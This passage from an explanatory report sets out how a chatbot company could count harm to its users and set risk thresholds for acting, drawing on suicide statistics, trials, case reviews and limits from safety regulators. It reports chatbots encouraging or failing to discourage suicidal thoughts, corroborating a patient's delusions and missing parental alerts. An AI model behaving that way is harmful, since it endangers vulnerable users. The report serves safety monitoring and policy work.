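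### Users, conversations and weeks

The same amount of distress produces different rates depending on whether the company divides by messages, conversations or users. OpenAI found signs of suicidal thoughts in 0.05 percent of messages, a third of the figure for users, even though its definition for messages was broader and included implicit signs. The rate per message falls when users send more messages about other topics. A rate per conversation hides a slow decline over weeks, because each conversation may look harmless by itself. Counting users avoids both problems, but a weekly count includes the same person again every week that the distress lasts, so multiplying 150,000 by 52 would overstate the number of people affected in a year.

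The company must also decide whether its threshold is a total or a rate. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) borrow from epidemiology the distinction between harm and exposure, which is the number of occasions on which the harm could occur. They estimated how often Americans sought support from chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and how often the chatbot encouraged these thoughts or failed to discourage them.

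| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% |

The chatbots became safer per conversation, but the total number of harmful responses rose by about two thirds. Mengesha and colleagues classify this trend as "mitigating", but add that the total can grow even when a trend has this label. The rate of harm is suited to deciding whether to keep a new version, because it shows whether the product is improving. For a change of course, the total matters more because it shows how much harm the company is doing. A company that promised to act only on the rate could triple its users, hurt more people every year and never reach its threshold.

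The totals in this example are probably much too high because Mengesha and colleagues applied OpenAI's 0.15 percent to every chatbot in every month and took the share of harmful responses from OpenAI's figures on deliberately difficult conversations. The direction of the trend is more believable than its size, but their model gave only a 59 percent probability to "mitigating" and about 10 percent to chatbots having become more harmful per conversation.

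An average over 100 million people can hide a small group for whom the product is dangerous. A company that suspects teenagers or people with schizophrenia are such a group needs to count harm to them separately.

### Who finds the harm, and how late

The company's own detectors work quickly and cover every conversation, but they miss some harmful content and flag some that is harmless. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledged that harmful content had slipped through, usually because the company's classifier underestimated how serious it was. The detectors also can't track what a user does after closing the app.

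Outside testers can check the safeguards without relying on the company. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers sent ChatGPT more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched a version for teenagers. They discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, and no alert reached the parent. ChatGPT also missed the institute's threshold, a safety score of 95 percent, in three of five main categories of harm, according to Mint's *Is ChatGPT safe for teens?* (2026). OpenAI objected that alerts can take hours to become active and that much of the testing may have finished before then. The testers answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough and still produced no timely alert. A test like this checks whether safeguards work, so it can trigger a repair before anyone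 is hurt, but it cannot show how many people have already been hurt.

Public databases of AI incidents draw mainly on news reports, which makes their counts unreliable. A threshold of "fifty reported incidents" would mostly measure how much journalists had written. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for their self-harm question, they found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. The 2025 entries covered between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations, almost all from two entries that described whole categories of harm, one of them based on OpenAI's statement about its suicidal users. In a similar monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, they found 77 matching entries for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general stories.

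Official death statistics are more complete but much slower. *‘Shift the narrative’ on suicide to prevent loss of 720,000 lives annually* (Global Issues, September 2025) used the latest available WHO data, which were from 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. National registers are usually quicker, but a chatbot may change several times before even a quick register publishes its data.

Some delay occurs after a company already has the evidence. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) traces what people knew about emotional reliance on ChatGPT and when. In August 2024, OpenAI described early signs in its safety report on the model GPT-4o, including language that suggested users were forming connections with it. In March 2025, it released the results of a four-week trial on the subject. In October 2025, fourteen months after the first report, it announced that emotional reliance would become part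 of its standard safety tests for new models. A decision rule could shorten this gap by setting a deadline for the company to start counting any harm its own staff have described.

### How many deaths to expect without the chatbot

Suppose the company decides to count suicides. WHO's *Suicide worldwide in 2021* puts the global number at 727,000 that year, and the International Association for Suicide Prevention's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025) gives the rate as 8.9 per 100,000 people. If we round that rate to 9 and assume the same 100 million people use the chatbot all year, about 9,000 of them, or 173 a week, would die by suicide even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone.

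Now suppose the chatbot raises the rate by 5 percent. This would mean 450 extra deaths a year, or about nine a week. When rare events occur independently, their number typically varies by about the square root of the expected number. For 173 expected deaths a week, that is about 13, so nine extra deaths would be hard to distinguish from ordinary weekly variation.

| | One week | One year |
|---|---|---|
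| Expected deaths | 173 | 9,000 |
| Extra deaths from a 5% increase | 9 | 450 |
| Typical variation by chance | 13 | 95 |
| Effect of a 7% error in the baseline | 12 | 630 |

Over a year, chance is a much smaller problem, because 450 is nearly five times the typical variation. But an error in the baseline grows in proportion to the number of deaths, so waiting does not help with it. The 7 percent in the table is the uncertainty in a competing estimate of the world total. *Global, regional, and national burden of suicide, 1990–2021* estimates that there were 746,000 suicides in 2021, with a range from 692,000 to 800,000. So even for the whole world, the uncertainty about the normal number of suicides is larger than the effect the company is looking for.

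The chatbot's users are also not a random sample of the world. The WHO's regional suicide rates run from 4.0 per 100,000 in the Eastern Mediterranean to 11.5 in Africa, so 100 million users could have 4,000 expected deaths or 11,500 depending on where they live. If all the users lived in the Eastern Mediterranean and a tenth were replaced by people from Africa, the expected number would rise by 750 without any change in the chatbot. The published rates are also adjusted to a standard mix of ages, which the users may not share. Rates change over time as well. Our World in Data's *Suicide rate, 2000 to 2021* (2024) shows that the rate fell 35 percent worldwide over those years but rose 22 percent in North America.

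The company could correct for country and age, but correcting for why people use the product would be harder. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* summarises surveys in which roughly 25 to 50 percent of respondents used chatbots for their mental health. If people turn to a chatbot because they are in distress, its users will have a higher suicide rate than other people of the same age in the same country, even if the chatbot helps every user.

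Using an earlier version of the chatbot as the baseline avoids much of this, since the users, their countries and their reasons stay roughly the same. But any harm common to both versions drops out of the comparison. Small increases can also add up. If ten successive versions are each 2 percent worse than the last, the tenth causes 22 percent more harm than the version before the first, even though no single increase looks alarming. The company could prevent this by comparing each new version with a fixed reference version as well as with its predecessor.

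### How to show that the product was the cause

In a case review, experts read the conversations and medical history of someone who came to harm and judge what part the chatbot played. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* is a typical example. The clinicians thought the chatbot was one of several influences on the patient's decline, but not the main cause of the psychosis. A review can show how a chatbot does harm, which engineers need to know, but not how many people would have been well without the chatbot.

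Digital Trends reports that The Wall Street Journal linked at least seven suicides in 2025 to long conversations with ChatGPT. Seven known cases would be less than 0.1% of the 9,000 suicides expected among the hypothetical chatbot's users, so they would be equally consistent with no excess deaths and with 450.

Researchers in Denmark searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT", including misspellings. PsyPost's *AI and mental health* reports that the search found 181 notes on 126 patients. Two researchers read the notes independently and settled their disagreements by discussion. They concluded that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of the patients, most commonly by worsening delusions (eleven cases).

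Aarhus University's *New research* says that the researchers had not proved a causal link between chatbot use and worsening symptoms. The study counted only cases that doctors had written down, so the true number is probably higher. The number of recorded cases rose over time, but the researchers attributed part of the increase to doctors' growing awareness of chatbots. Some patients also seemed to benefit from using chatbots. OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, omits the caveat about causation and presents the study as having found that chatbots can worsen symptoms.

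Randomised trials give stronger evidence about cause because they assign people at random to use the chatbot or not, but there are still few of them. The four-week trial whose results OpenAI released in March 2025 compared ways of using a chatbot, such as text and voice. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) points out that the trial had no group that went without a chatbot.

For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants, about half of them for two weeks and the others for a single day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, by a tenth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people normally differ from one another), and also reported seeing more people in person. The difference in loneliness remained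 two weeks after the trial. But the researchers found no significant effect on emotional state or on broader psychological well-being.

This is good evidence that everyday use of a chatbot can make people slightly lonelier, perhaps because they ask it things they would otherwise have asked a friend. The evidence is limited because about a quarter of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14 percent of the two-week group, and everyone in the study was willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for work and similar tasks, so the study provides little evidence about people in a crisis.

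Other trials have had mixed results. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes one in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for three weeks. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), people who used an app designed to improve well-being became less lonely over a semester than people who did not. The effect may well depend on the product, so a company cannot rely on a result from somebody else's chatbot.

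None of these trials could detect a change in suicides. At the world suicide rate, we would expect one suicide in about 460 repetitions of a two-week trial with 625 people. A company with 100 million users can run a much larger experiment by giving a new version to a randomly chosen half of its users four weeks before the other half and comparing the number of suicides in each. Random assignment makes the halves alike, so the company no longer needs to know the normal suicide rate.

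Even then, chance variation remains a problem. Each half would have about 346 suicides in four weeks. A version that raised the rate by 5 percent would add about 17, but the two halves would typically differ by about 26 by chance. If the company could count attempts, at twenty for each death, the same 5 percent would add about 346 attempts against a typical chance difference of about 120, so the increase would be detectable. OpenAI compares its model versions only on their replies, which are far more common than attempts, but this doesn't establish whether better replies lead to fewer injuries.

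The company would need linked health records to count deaths and attempts in each half. An independent body would match data on who used which version with hospital and death records, and return only the totals. The Danish study had the records but not the usage data, so nobody knows how many of the 54,000 patients used a chatbot without trouble. Linked records alone would not show whether the chatbot made people ill or they turned to it because they were ill. Combining the records with a staggered release would avoid this problem, because a random draw would decide who got the new version. Privacy law and the need for consent make such a study difficult, but medical researchers regularly deal with both.

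### Whether lives saved can offset lives lost

A chatbot that harms some users may talk others out of suicide. Mengesha and colleagues hold that a full analysis should subtract the harm AI prevents from the harm it causes, and there is a good argument for this. If the invented chatbot causes 300 deaths a year and prevents 500, withdrawing it would lead to 200 more deaths a year. A company that counted only the 300 might also make its chatbot refuse all talk of suicide, which would reduce harmful replies but also end the conversations that had been helping people.

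In a similar case in 1999, the maker of RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhoea, withdrew it after US investigators linked it to a bowel obstruction in roughly one infant in 10,000. The virus killed few American infants but hundreds of thousands of children a year in poorer countries, where the vaccine would probably have prevented many more deaths than it caused. The balance of benefit and harm from a chatbot could also differ from place to place, depending on whether a suicidal person has anyone else to turn to.

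The company's choice of measure partly determines whether it subtracts the lives saved. A comparison of total deaths between two groups of users reflects both the deaths the chatbot prevented and those it caused, so the result is already a net figure. Case reviews and counts of harmful replies include only the harm. A company that uses both kinds of measure should avoid subtracting the benefits twice.

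The argument for subtracting lives saved from deaths caused applies when the company is deciding whether to withdraw the chatbot, but not when it is deciding whether to repair it. If a better filter would prevent 250 of the 300 deaths without affecting the 500 people the chatbot saves, those 500 lives do not excuse the 250 deaths, because the company could have saved both groups. When deciding on repairs, it should compare the chatbot with the best version it could offer, and so count the harm in full.

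A net figure can also hide a group that is harmed without benefiting. If the chatbot prevents 500 deaths among adults and causes 100 among teenagers, it saves 400 lives on net, but the company could restrict it to adults and keep almost all the benefit. Many people would object to the trade-off even if no such restriction were possible, because the teenagers never agreed to bear the risk for the adults.

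Benefits are also easier to exaggerate than harms. A death leaves a record and a family who may ask questions, but the evidence that a death was prevented is at most a grateful message from someone who might have survived anyway. The trial of the well-being app found less loneliness but did not test whether the app saved lives. A company that wants to subtract lives saved from lives lost should need the same kind of evidence for lives saved as it demands for lives lost. Until it has that evidence, it should record the benefit as unknown.

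## Setting the number

### How to write a risk threshold

A risk threshold combines an amount of harm, a probability and a period of time. The general form is

P(harm ≥ S) ≤ p

which means that the probability of harm of size S or greater, within the stated period, must not exceed p. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates dangers arising from work, has a limit of this form for large industrial sites. In HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), an accident that kills 50 or more people at once counts as intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than one in 5,000 a year. Here S is 50 deaths in one event, p is 1 in 5,000, and the period is a year.

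Many dangers existed before the product did. For these, a company can limit the increase in probability that the product causes, which is the marginal form:

P(harm ≥ S with the product) − P(harm ≥ S without it) ≤ d

where d is the largest increase the company will accept. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, prefer this form for dangers such as cyberattacks, which AI may make worse but did not create. They add that the increase should be absolute, because a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks.

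Both forms suit rare disasters better than harms that happen every week. If the invented chatbot with 100 million users does any serious harm, it will almost certainly contribute to at least one death a year, so S has to be a yearly total. Suppose the company wants no more than a 5 percent chance of causing 100 or more deaths in a year. If the deaths occur independently, it has to keep the expected number to about 84, because a higher expected number would raise the chance of reaching 100 above 5 percent.

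The company also has to decide which harms share a limit. US regulators used to cap three dangers of a rocket launch (explosive debris, toxic release and blast) at 30 in a million each. In 2016 they replaced these caps with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which left the total about the same. A chatbot company that allowed 100 deaths a year each from suicide, psychosis and eating disorders would be accepting 300 deaths a year.

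### From a risk threshold to a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues advise developers to set risk thresholds but, for now, to make most of their decisions with capability thresholds. To set a capability threshold, the developer first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then builds a risk model, which traces the steps from an AI system's abilities to a harm, and looks for the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit.

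Suppose a developer decides that its model may raise the yearly probability of a biological attack with at least 1,000 deaths by no more than 0.1 percentage points. Suppose also that 20 novices a year would attempt such an attack, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. Without the model, the yearly probability of an attack is about 0.2 percent. If the model raised each novice's chance by half, to 1.5 in 10,000, the probability would be about 0.3 percent, an increase equal to the developer's limit. The developer would therefore set its capability threshold at the test result that corresponds to a 50 percent improvement in a novice's chance of success.

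Nobody knows whether 20 is the right figure. If 200 people would try, a model would use up the same allowance by improving each person's chances by only 5 percent, so the capability threshold would have to be far lower. Koessler and colleagues think estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to settle such decisions alone. They want risk thresholds to inform the choice of capability thresholds, along with expert judgement and ordinary principles of safe design.

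They still see good reasons to set a risk threshold. It concerns the harm itself, whereas a worrying capability may turn out to be harmless. A developer can also use the same unit for cyberattacks and biological weapons, so it is less likely to be strict about one and lax about the other. Setting the limit before seeing the estimate also makes it harder for the developer to decide that whatever the estimate shows is acceptable.

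The developer could respond by producing a lower estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or require companies to ask different assessors about different steps of an attack, so that no assessor judges the total.

The main argument for relying on capabilities is that there is no data about past incidents. Developers have no record of pandemics started with AI, for example. The argument is weaker for the harm a chatbot does to its own users, because distressed people talk to chatbots every week. For this kind of harm, a developer can turn a risk threshold directly into a harm threshold. If it accepts a yearly risk of death of one in a million for each of its 100 million users, it should act when excess deaths reach 100 a year.

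### Borrowing a limit from another industry

The company still needs a reason to choose one in a million over some other figure. As far as Koessler and colleagues could tell, most regulators reviewed and copied the limits of other industries or countries. This is quick, and a limit that has survived decades of public argument has some authority.

HSE regards a yearly risk of death of one in a million as very low, both for workers and for the public. It suggests that a risk above 1 in 1,000 a year is unacceptable for all but fairly exceptional groups of workers. For members of the public who bear a risk "in the wider interest of society", it puts the limit at 1 in 10,000. HSE calls risks between one in a million and these upper limits tolerable, meaning that society will live with them for the sake of the benefits if they are properly controlled. A company must keep reducing a tolerable risk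 until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the gain.

The best-known limit in aviation is much smaller. In *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) advises aircraft makers to keep the average probability of each "catastrophic" failure condition on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, or less. Such a condition would kill two or more people and usually destroy the aircraft. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that the number comes from the aim of having less than one accident from system failures per 10 million flight hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, each one gets a hundredth of that allowance, which is one in a billion. The FAA allows a probability a hundred times higher for "hazardous" conditions, which could seriously injure or kill a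 small number of people.

If each user of the invented chatbot spends an hour a week with it, the total is 5.2 billion hours a year, and the borrowed limits give these results:

| Borrowed limit | Official figure | What it would allow the chatbot each year |
|---|---|---|
| HSE, very low risk | 1 in a million per year | 100 deaths |
| HSE, upper limit for the public | 1 in 10,000 per year | 10,000 deaths |
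| HSE, upper limit for workers | 1 in 1,000 per year | 100,000 deaths |
| FAA, each catastrophic condition | 1 in a billion per hour | About 5 events, each with two or more deaths |
| FAA, each hazardous condition | 1 in 10 million per hour | About 520 events with serious or fatal injuries |

A company could therefore defend almost any number by choosing which industry to copy. HSE's upper limit for the public would allow the chatbot to more than double the 9,000 suicides a year expected among its users without it, and almost nobody would accept that. The limit of 100 deaths is more sensible, but an excess that small would not show up reliably in a yearly count of suicides, so the company would have to count something more frequent, such as suicide attempts.

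The numbers also depend on the circumstances in which people set them. The FAA has kept the values that regulators derived for Concorde. It considers them acceptable because aircraft that met them and were designed to survive the failure of any one part have proved safe in service. It warns that they are not goals for the accident rate, and that meeting one in a billion is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. Aircraft makers can measure how often a valve sticks and calculate how often two valves will stick on the same flight. A chatbot has no parts with known failure rates, so its maker could not do the calculation the limit was designed for.

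HSE's limit of 50 deaths in one accident came from a political decision about the industrial sites on Canvey Island, on the Thames, whose risks ministers judged just tolerable after improvements. HSE calls its figures guidelines to be interpreted with common sense, and notes that the upper limits for individuals "rarely bite" because most British industries do much better. Its general approach grew out of guidance on nuclear power stations. That guidance, published by Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, explains that other industries do not have precisely the same limits because people accept some risks more readily than others.

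Limits for similar accidents vary widely between countries. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits for accidents with 1,000 deaths. British regulators treated a probability of 1 in 10,000 a year as unacceptable for the transport of dangerous substances. Swiss regulators set the limit for fixed installations and tunnels at 1 in a billion a year, 100,000 times stricter. A company that borrows a limit should therefore explain why its product resembles the industry the limit came from, particularly if the product is a chatbot that people confide in, for which neither tunnels nor aircraft are an obvious model.

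### A limit per person and a limit on the total

With 100 million users, a limit of a one-in-a-million risk of death per person is equivalent to a limit of 100 deaths in total, but the two limits differ if the number of users changes.

| Users | Deaths a year if each user may face a risk of one in a million | Risk per user if the total may reach 100 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | 1 in 10,000 |
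| 100 million | 100 | 1 in a million |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 1 in 10 million |

Suppose a company launches a companion app that attracts a million users and contributes to 50 deaths in its first year. That is a risk of 1 in 20,000 per user, or 50 times the limit per person, so a company with that limit would have to act, while a company with only a limit on total deaths would be at half its limit and would not. Suppose instead that a chatbot grows from 100 million users to a billion while the yearly risk to each user falls from one in a million to one in two million. The chatbot stays within the limit per person, but the yearly total rises from 100 deaths to 500.

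A limit on harm per person protects the users of a dangerous product even when there are few of them. Adding a limit on total harm also protects society from a product that is fairly safe for each user but has a great many users. HSE recognises both concerns. It writes that a low average risk to each individual can still add up to a total that the public will not accept, and gives the reaction to a railway disaster as an example.

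A company can also evade a limit on the total by dividing up its products. If it splits its chatbot into ten apps, each with its own limit of 100 deaths, it has raised its total limit to 1,000. The limit should therefore cover everything the company offers.

Neither limit protects a small group that bears most of the risk. Suppose a million of the 100 million users are teenagers who each face a risk of 1 in 10,000, and nobody else faces any risk. There will be 100 deaths, and the average risk will be exactly one in a million. The company will have stayed within both limits while exposing the teenagers to a risk a hundred times higher than the figure it publishes. HSE notes that hazards with a low average risk can fall unfairly on the young, the old or other susceptible people. Koessler and colleagues mention that US oil and gas facilities have to meet stricter limits where they put schools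 and hospitals at risk. A chatbot company could also protect vulnerable groups by applying the per-person limit separately to each group it has reason to worry about.

Regulators often set a separate limit for deaths that happen together, and some make it stricter as the accident gets larger. The Dutch limit for nuclear accidents is 1 in 100,000 a year for ten deaths and 1 in 10 million for a hundred, so an accident with ten times as many deaths must be a hundred times less likely. One argument for this is that a disaster can overwhelm hospitals or destroy a whole town. But deaths caused by a chatbot usually happen one at a time, so such a limit would rarely apply.

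### Weighing costs against benefits

Unlike copying an existing limit, cost-benefit analysis tries to work out what the harm is worth. The company estimates what users gain from the product, what harm it does and what it would cost to reduce that harm, then sets the threshold at the point where more harm would outweigh the benefit. Few regulators seem to have done this systematically, but Koessler and colleagues think it may be necessary for AI, because there may be no other industry with comparable benefits.

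They found one clear exception among regulators, in shipping. Maritime regulators worked out how much benefit society should receive for each death it accepts. The regulators took this ratio from aviation, which has good statistics and an excellent safety record, and measured benefits by companies' revenues.

This method would produce odd results for a chatbot. Suppose the ratio were $50 million of revenue for each death. A chatbot that earned $5 billion a year would be allowed 100 deaths a year. If the company doubled its prices and kept all its customers, it would be allowed 200, although only its shareholders would be better off. Benefits to people who used the free version would count only if those people saw advertisements. Koessler and colleagues point out that revenue also misses many benefits to society, such as scientific advances.

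A company could measure benefits directly, for example by finding out how many users learned something useful or got help they could not otherwise have had. It would still need to decide how many hours of saved work make up for a death. It would be making this decision about other people's lives while its income depended on the answer, and the users who gain are often not the ones harmed. These are strong reasons for someone outside the company to set the ratio of benefit to harm, or at least to see the calculation.

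Cost-benefit analysis is much more useful for deciding on a repair. If a filter costs $2 million a year, prevents ten deaths and inconveniences hardly anyone, the company should install it even if the yearly total is far below 100. HSE treats tolerable risks this way, expecting companies to make cheap improvements even when they are under the upper limit.

The analysis also has to allow for error. If the company sets the number too low, it may withdraw a product that was doing more good than harm, but if the number is too high, people may die before the company acts. Koessler and colleagues recommend a larger margin of safety when a harm is more serious and harder to reverse. By this reasoning, the threshold for deaths should be well below the point at which the best estimates of harm and benefit balance, while the threshold for mild dependence on a chatbot could be closer to it.

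### Comparing with what people would use instead

A third way to choose a number is to require the product to be no more harmful than its alternatives. When US regulators set safety goals for nuclear power, they compared it with coal, the competing source of electricity. The comparison is attractive because people who lose one product usually turn to another. If the kettle maker's customers would otherwise boil water in open pans, and pans scald more people, a recall could lead to more burns.

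What people would have done without a chatbot varies from user to user. Somebody who asks it about a rash might otherwise have used a search engine. Somebody who tells it that he wants to die might have called a helpline, talked to his brother or told nobody. A company that compares its chatbot only with getting no help will make the chatbot look better than it is.

The hardest disagreement is over whether to measure a model's risk against rivals' products. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that developers increasingly rely on marginal risk, the difference in risk from a chosen baseline, but choose different baselines. A developer may find that its model increases risk greatly compared with a world without AI, but hardly at all compared with the AI systems already on sale.

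There is a serious argument for taking rivals into account when setting the threshold. Suppose three companies run nearly identical chatbots, each with 100 million users, and each chatbot causes 300 deaths a year. If one company withdraws and all its users move to the other two, it loses its business and 900 people still die each year. A threshold is supposed to prevent harm, so a company might reasonably ask whether crossing it should force the company to withdraw in this case.

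But the other two companies can make the same argument. Each can truthfully say that its chatbot adds nothing to the total, so none of them crosses a threshold for marginal risk, and the 900 deaths continue. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking whether a harm would have happened "but for the model", but this ordinary test of causation has the same defect. If a user would have moved to a rival and suffered the same harm, none of the three companies counts as the cause under this test.

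Koessler and colleagues worry especially about including systems that rivals are expected to release. Each company might then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. A company could even justify its behavior by pointing to a rival product that is never released.

Much of the dispute disappears once the company says what action it is considering. Rivals are irrelevant to whether it should repair its chatbot, because its users will stay. If a repair prevents 200 of the 300 deaths, it saves those 200 people whatever other companies do. If the company is considering withdrawing the chatbot, it needs evidence about where users would go. If half of them would move to an equally harmful rival and the rest would do without, a withdrawal would prevent about 150 deaths. If the rival were safer, a withdrawal would prevent more.

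A change of course is also different because one company's choice can affect the whole industry. If the largest developer stopped releasing a certain kind of companion app, its rivals might find it harder to defend their own, or regulators might ask why those rivals had not done the same. The rivals might instead take its customers and carry on. Nobody can calculate these effects reliably, and a company that wants to continue will tend to assume that its rivals would take its customers.

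For its threshold, a developer should measure harm against a world without its product or rivals' equivalents. Otherwise, a whole industry could become more dangerous while each company stayed below its limit. The developer can consider rivals later, when it decides whether withdrawing the product would help, and should then publish its evidence about where users would go.

### Counting cases

A company can also set its threshold as a number of cases, which requires no probabilities or baselines. US law has a rule of this kind for consumer products. Section 37 of the *Consumer Product Safety Act* applies when, within a set two-year period, at least three lawsuits over death or grievous bodily injury involving the same model of a product end in a settlement involving the manufacturer or a judgment for the injured side. The manufacturer then has 30 days to report the lawsuits to the Consumer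 Product Safety Commission.

The rule is narrower than it first appears. A suit that has only been filed does not count. The two-year periods are fixed. The first began on 1 January 1991, so the current one runs from January 2025 through December 2026. A manufacturer that settled two cases in December 2026 and a third in January 2027 would not have reached three in either period. Several lawsuits over one incident count as one, under a rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (1992). But the three injuries can be of different kinds and have different alleged causes, according to the 2014 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations.

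After three court cases, the manufacturer only has to send a report. It does not have to recall anything, reveal how much it paid or admit that the product was at fault. The low number is therefore reasonable, since three cases are enough to justify a look at a product but would often be too few to justify banning it.

A count is useful because outsiders can check it. Nobody has to estimate how many people would have been injured anyway, and a company can hardly dispute that it has settled a third lawsuit. The rule also works for harms nobody foresaw, as does a limit on burns from any cause.

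A count does not adjust for how many people use the product. Three deaths among 10,000 users would be alarming, but among 100 million they would be very little evidence of the average risk. Lawsuits are also slow, and many people who are harmed never sue. A chatbot may go through a dozen versions before three cases have ended. If each version counted as a separate model, as it might where its design or warnings differed in ways that affected safety, the count might never reach three. A chatbot company that adopted such a rule should count complaints or confirmed injuries across versions, instead of finished lawsuits. It should also use a rolling period, so that a case does not drop out of the count just because a new year has begun.

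### Acting on a single event

Some events are serious enough, or revealing enough, that a company should not wait for a second one. Under a similar FAA rule for aircraft design, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, and the manufacturer generally has to assume that any one part will fail during a flight, however unlikely. The rule does not depend on calculated probabilities, so it still protects passengers if the engineers get them wrong.

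The corresponding rule for a product in use would list events that should be impossible if its safeguards work. For the chatbot, the list might include encouraging a child to carry out a suicide plan the child has described. One such conversation would prove that several safeguards had failed together, whether or not the child came to harm. The company could act within hours, without estimating a baseline.

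The weakness of this approach is that with enough users, even very rare failures happen regularly. If the chatbot holds a billion conversations a week, a one-in-a-billion failure will happen about once a week. A company that withdrew its chatbot after every grave failure could never keep it on the market, and it would soon start to interpret its list very narrowly. The list therefore has to be short. A single event is also a better reason to investigate or to suspend one feature than to discontinue the product.

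The company can combine these methods. It might accept a yearly risk of no more than one in a million for each user, check that limit separately for teenagers and other vulnerable groups, and cap total excess deaths at 100 a year however much the company grows. It might also keep a short list of single events so grave that it would change course without waiting for a yearly total. Another company could reasonably choose 50 deaths or 200, because the methods above don't single out 100. Even a rough number is useful, because a company that has chosen 100 cannot easily claim later that 1,000 was acceptable, though it may dispute whether it really caused 110.

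### What companies have published

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. Companies can keep this promise by defining their thresholds in terms of capabilities, without stating a probability. The following month, Koessler and colleagues wrote that developers did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept.

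Some researchers have since recommended thresholds to help companies keep the promise. The recommendations cover eight kinds of risk, including weapons, cyberattacks, persuasion, discrimination and socioeconomic disruption. Because data are scarce and AI is changing quickly, the researchers advise companies to aim for good thresholds rather than wait for perfect ones. This is sound advice for harm thresholds too, although the recommendations are mainly about preventing intolerable outcomes before they occur.

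Developers have mostly based their thresholds on capabilities. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* found in April 2026 that these thresholds often left out factors outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's framework 4 percent for setting a risk tolerance. The developer said it would not tolerate certain risks of "severe harm" but did not define the term. It also promised to bring risks to an "acceptable" level, which the assessors found vague. They wanted a maximum for each kind of risk, ideally stated as a probability and an amount of harm, such as deaths or economic damage.

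OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which includes thousands of deaths or grave injuries, sets a value for S but not for p. If OpenAI estimated that a new model had a 1 percent chance of causing harm on that scale within a year, an outsider could not tell from the definition whether the company would consider that risk too high.

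## Deciding when the evidence is strong enough to act

A count of harms varies by chance even when the product stays the same, so a company can make two kinds of mistake with any threshold. A false alarm happens when chance pushes the count over the threshold although the product is no more harmful than before. A missed harm happens when the product has become more harmful but the count does not cross the threshold in time. Raising the threshold makes false alarms rarer but missed harms more common. To reduce both, the company needs more data or a better way of using the data it has.

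### What weekly checks do to the error rate

Suppose reviewers for the invented chatbot normally confirm 10 cases a week in which a harmful reply led to an injury. If the cases occur independently, the weekly count follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of exactly k cases is

P(X = k) = e^(−λ) λ^k / k!

where λ is the average, here 10. By this formula, the chance of 16 or more cases in a week is 4.9 percent. A threshold of 16 therefore looks fairly safe, because it would mislead the company in only one week out of 20. But the company checks 52 times a year. The chance of getting through all 52 weeks without a false alarm is 0.951 multiplied by itself 52 times, which is about 7 percent. In the other 93 percent of years, the company will have at least one false alarm.

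The developer could raise the threshold to 19 cases a week, or keep it at 16 and act only when two weeks in a row reach it. Both rules reduce false alarms but take longer to detect real harm. In the table, the wait includes the week in which the rule is met, and the extra cases are those above the normal 10 a week.

| Rule | Years with a false alarm | Wait if harm rises to 20 a week | Extra cases by then | Wait if harm rises to 15 a week | Extra cases by then |
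|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 or more in one week | 93% | 1.2 weeks | 12 | 2.3 weeks | 12 |
| 19 or more in one week | 31% | 1.6 weeks | 16 | 5.5 weeks | 28 |
| 16 or more, two weeks in a row | 11% | 2.6 weeks | 26 | 7.7 weeks | 38 |

All three rules catch a doubling of harm quickly. They differ much more when harm rises by half, because a typical week then has 15 cases and stays just under the threshold. The best rule depends on what the company does when the alarm goes off. Two or three false alarms a year waste little time if three engineers spend a day reading conversations after each one, but one a year is too many if the company withdraws the chatbot.

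These figures assume that the cases are independent, but they may not be. A news story about chatbots could prompt many people to report old injuries in the same week. If the variance of the counts were 20 instead of the 10 that the Poisson formula predicts, then under a common model for clustered counts the threshold of 19 would give a false alarm in about 90 percent of years instead of 31 percent. The company should therefore check how much its past counts have varied before it relies on the formula.

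### Tests that allow repeated looks

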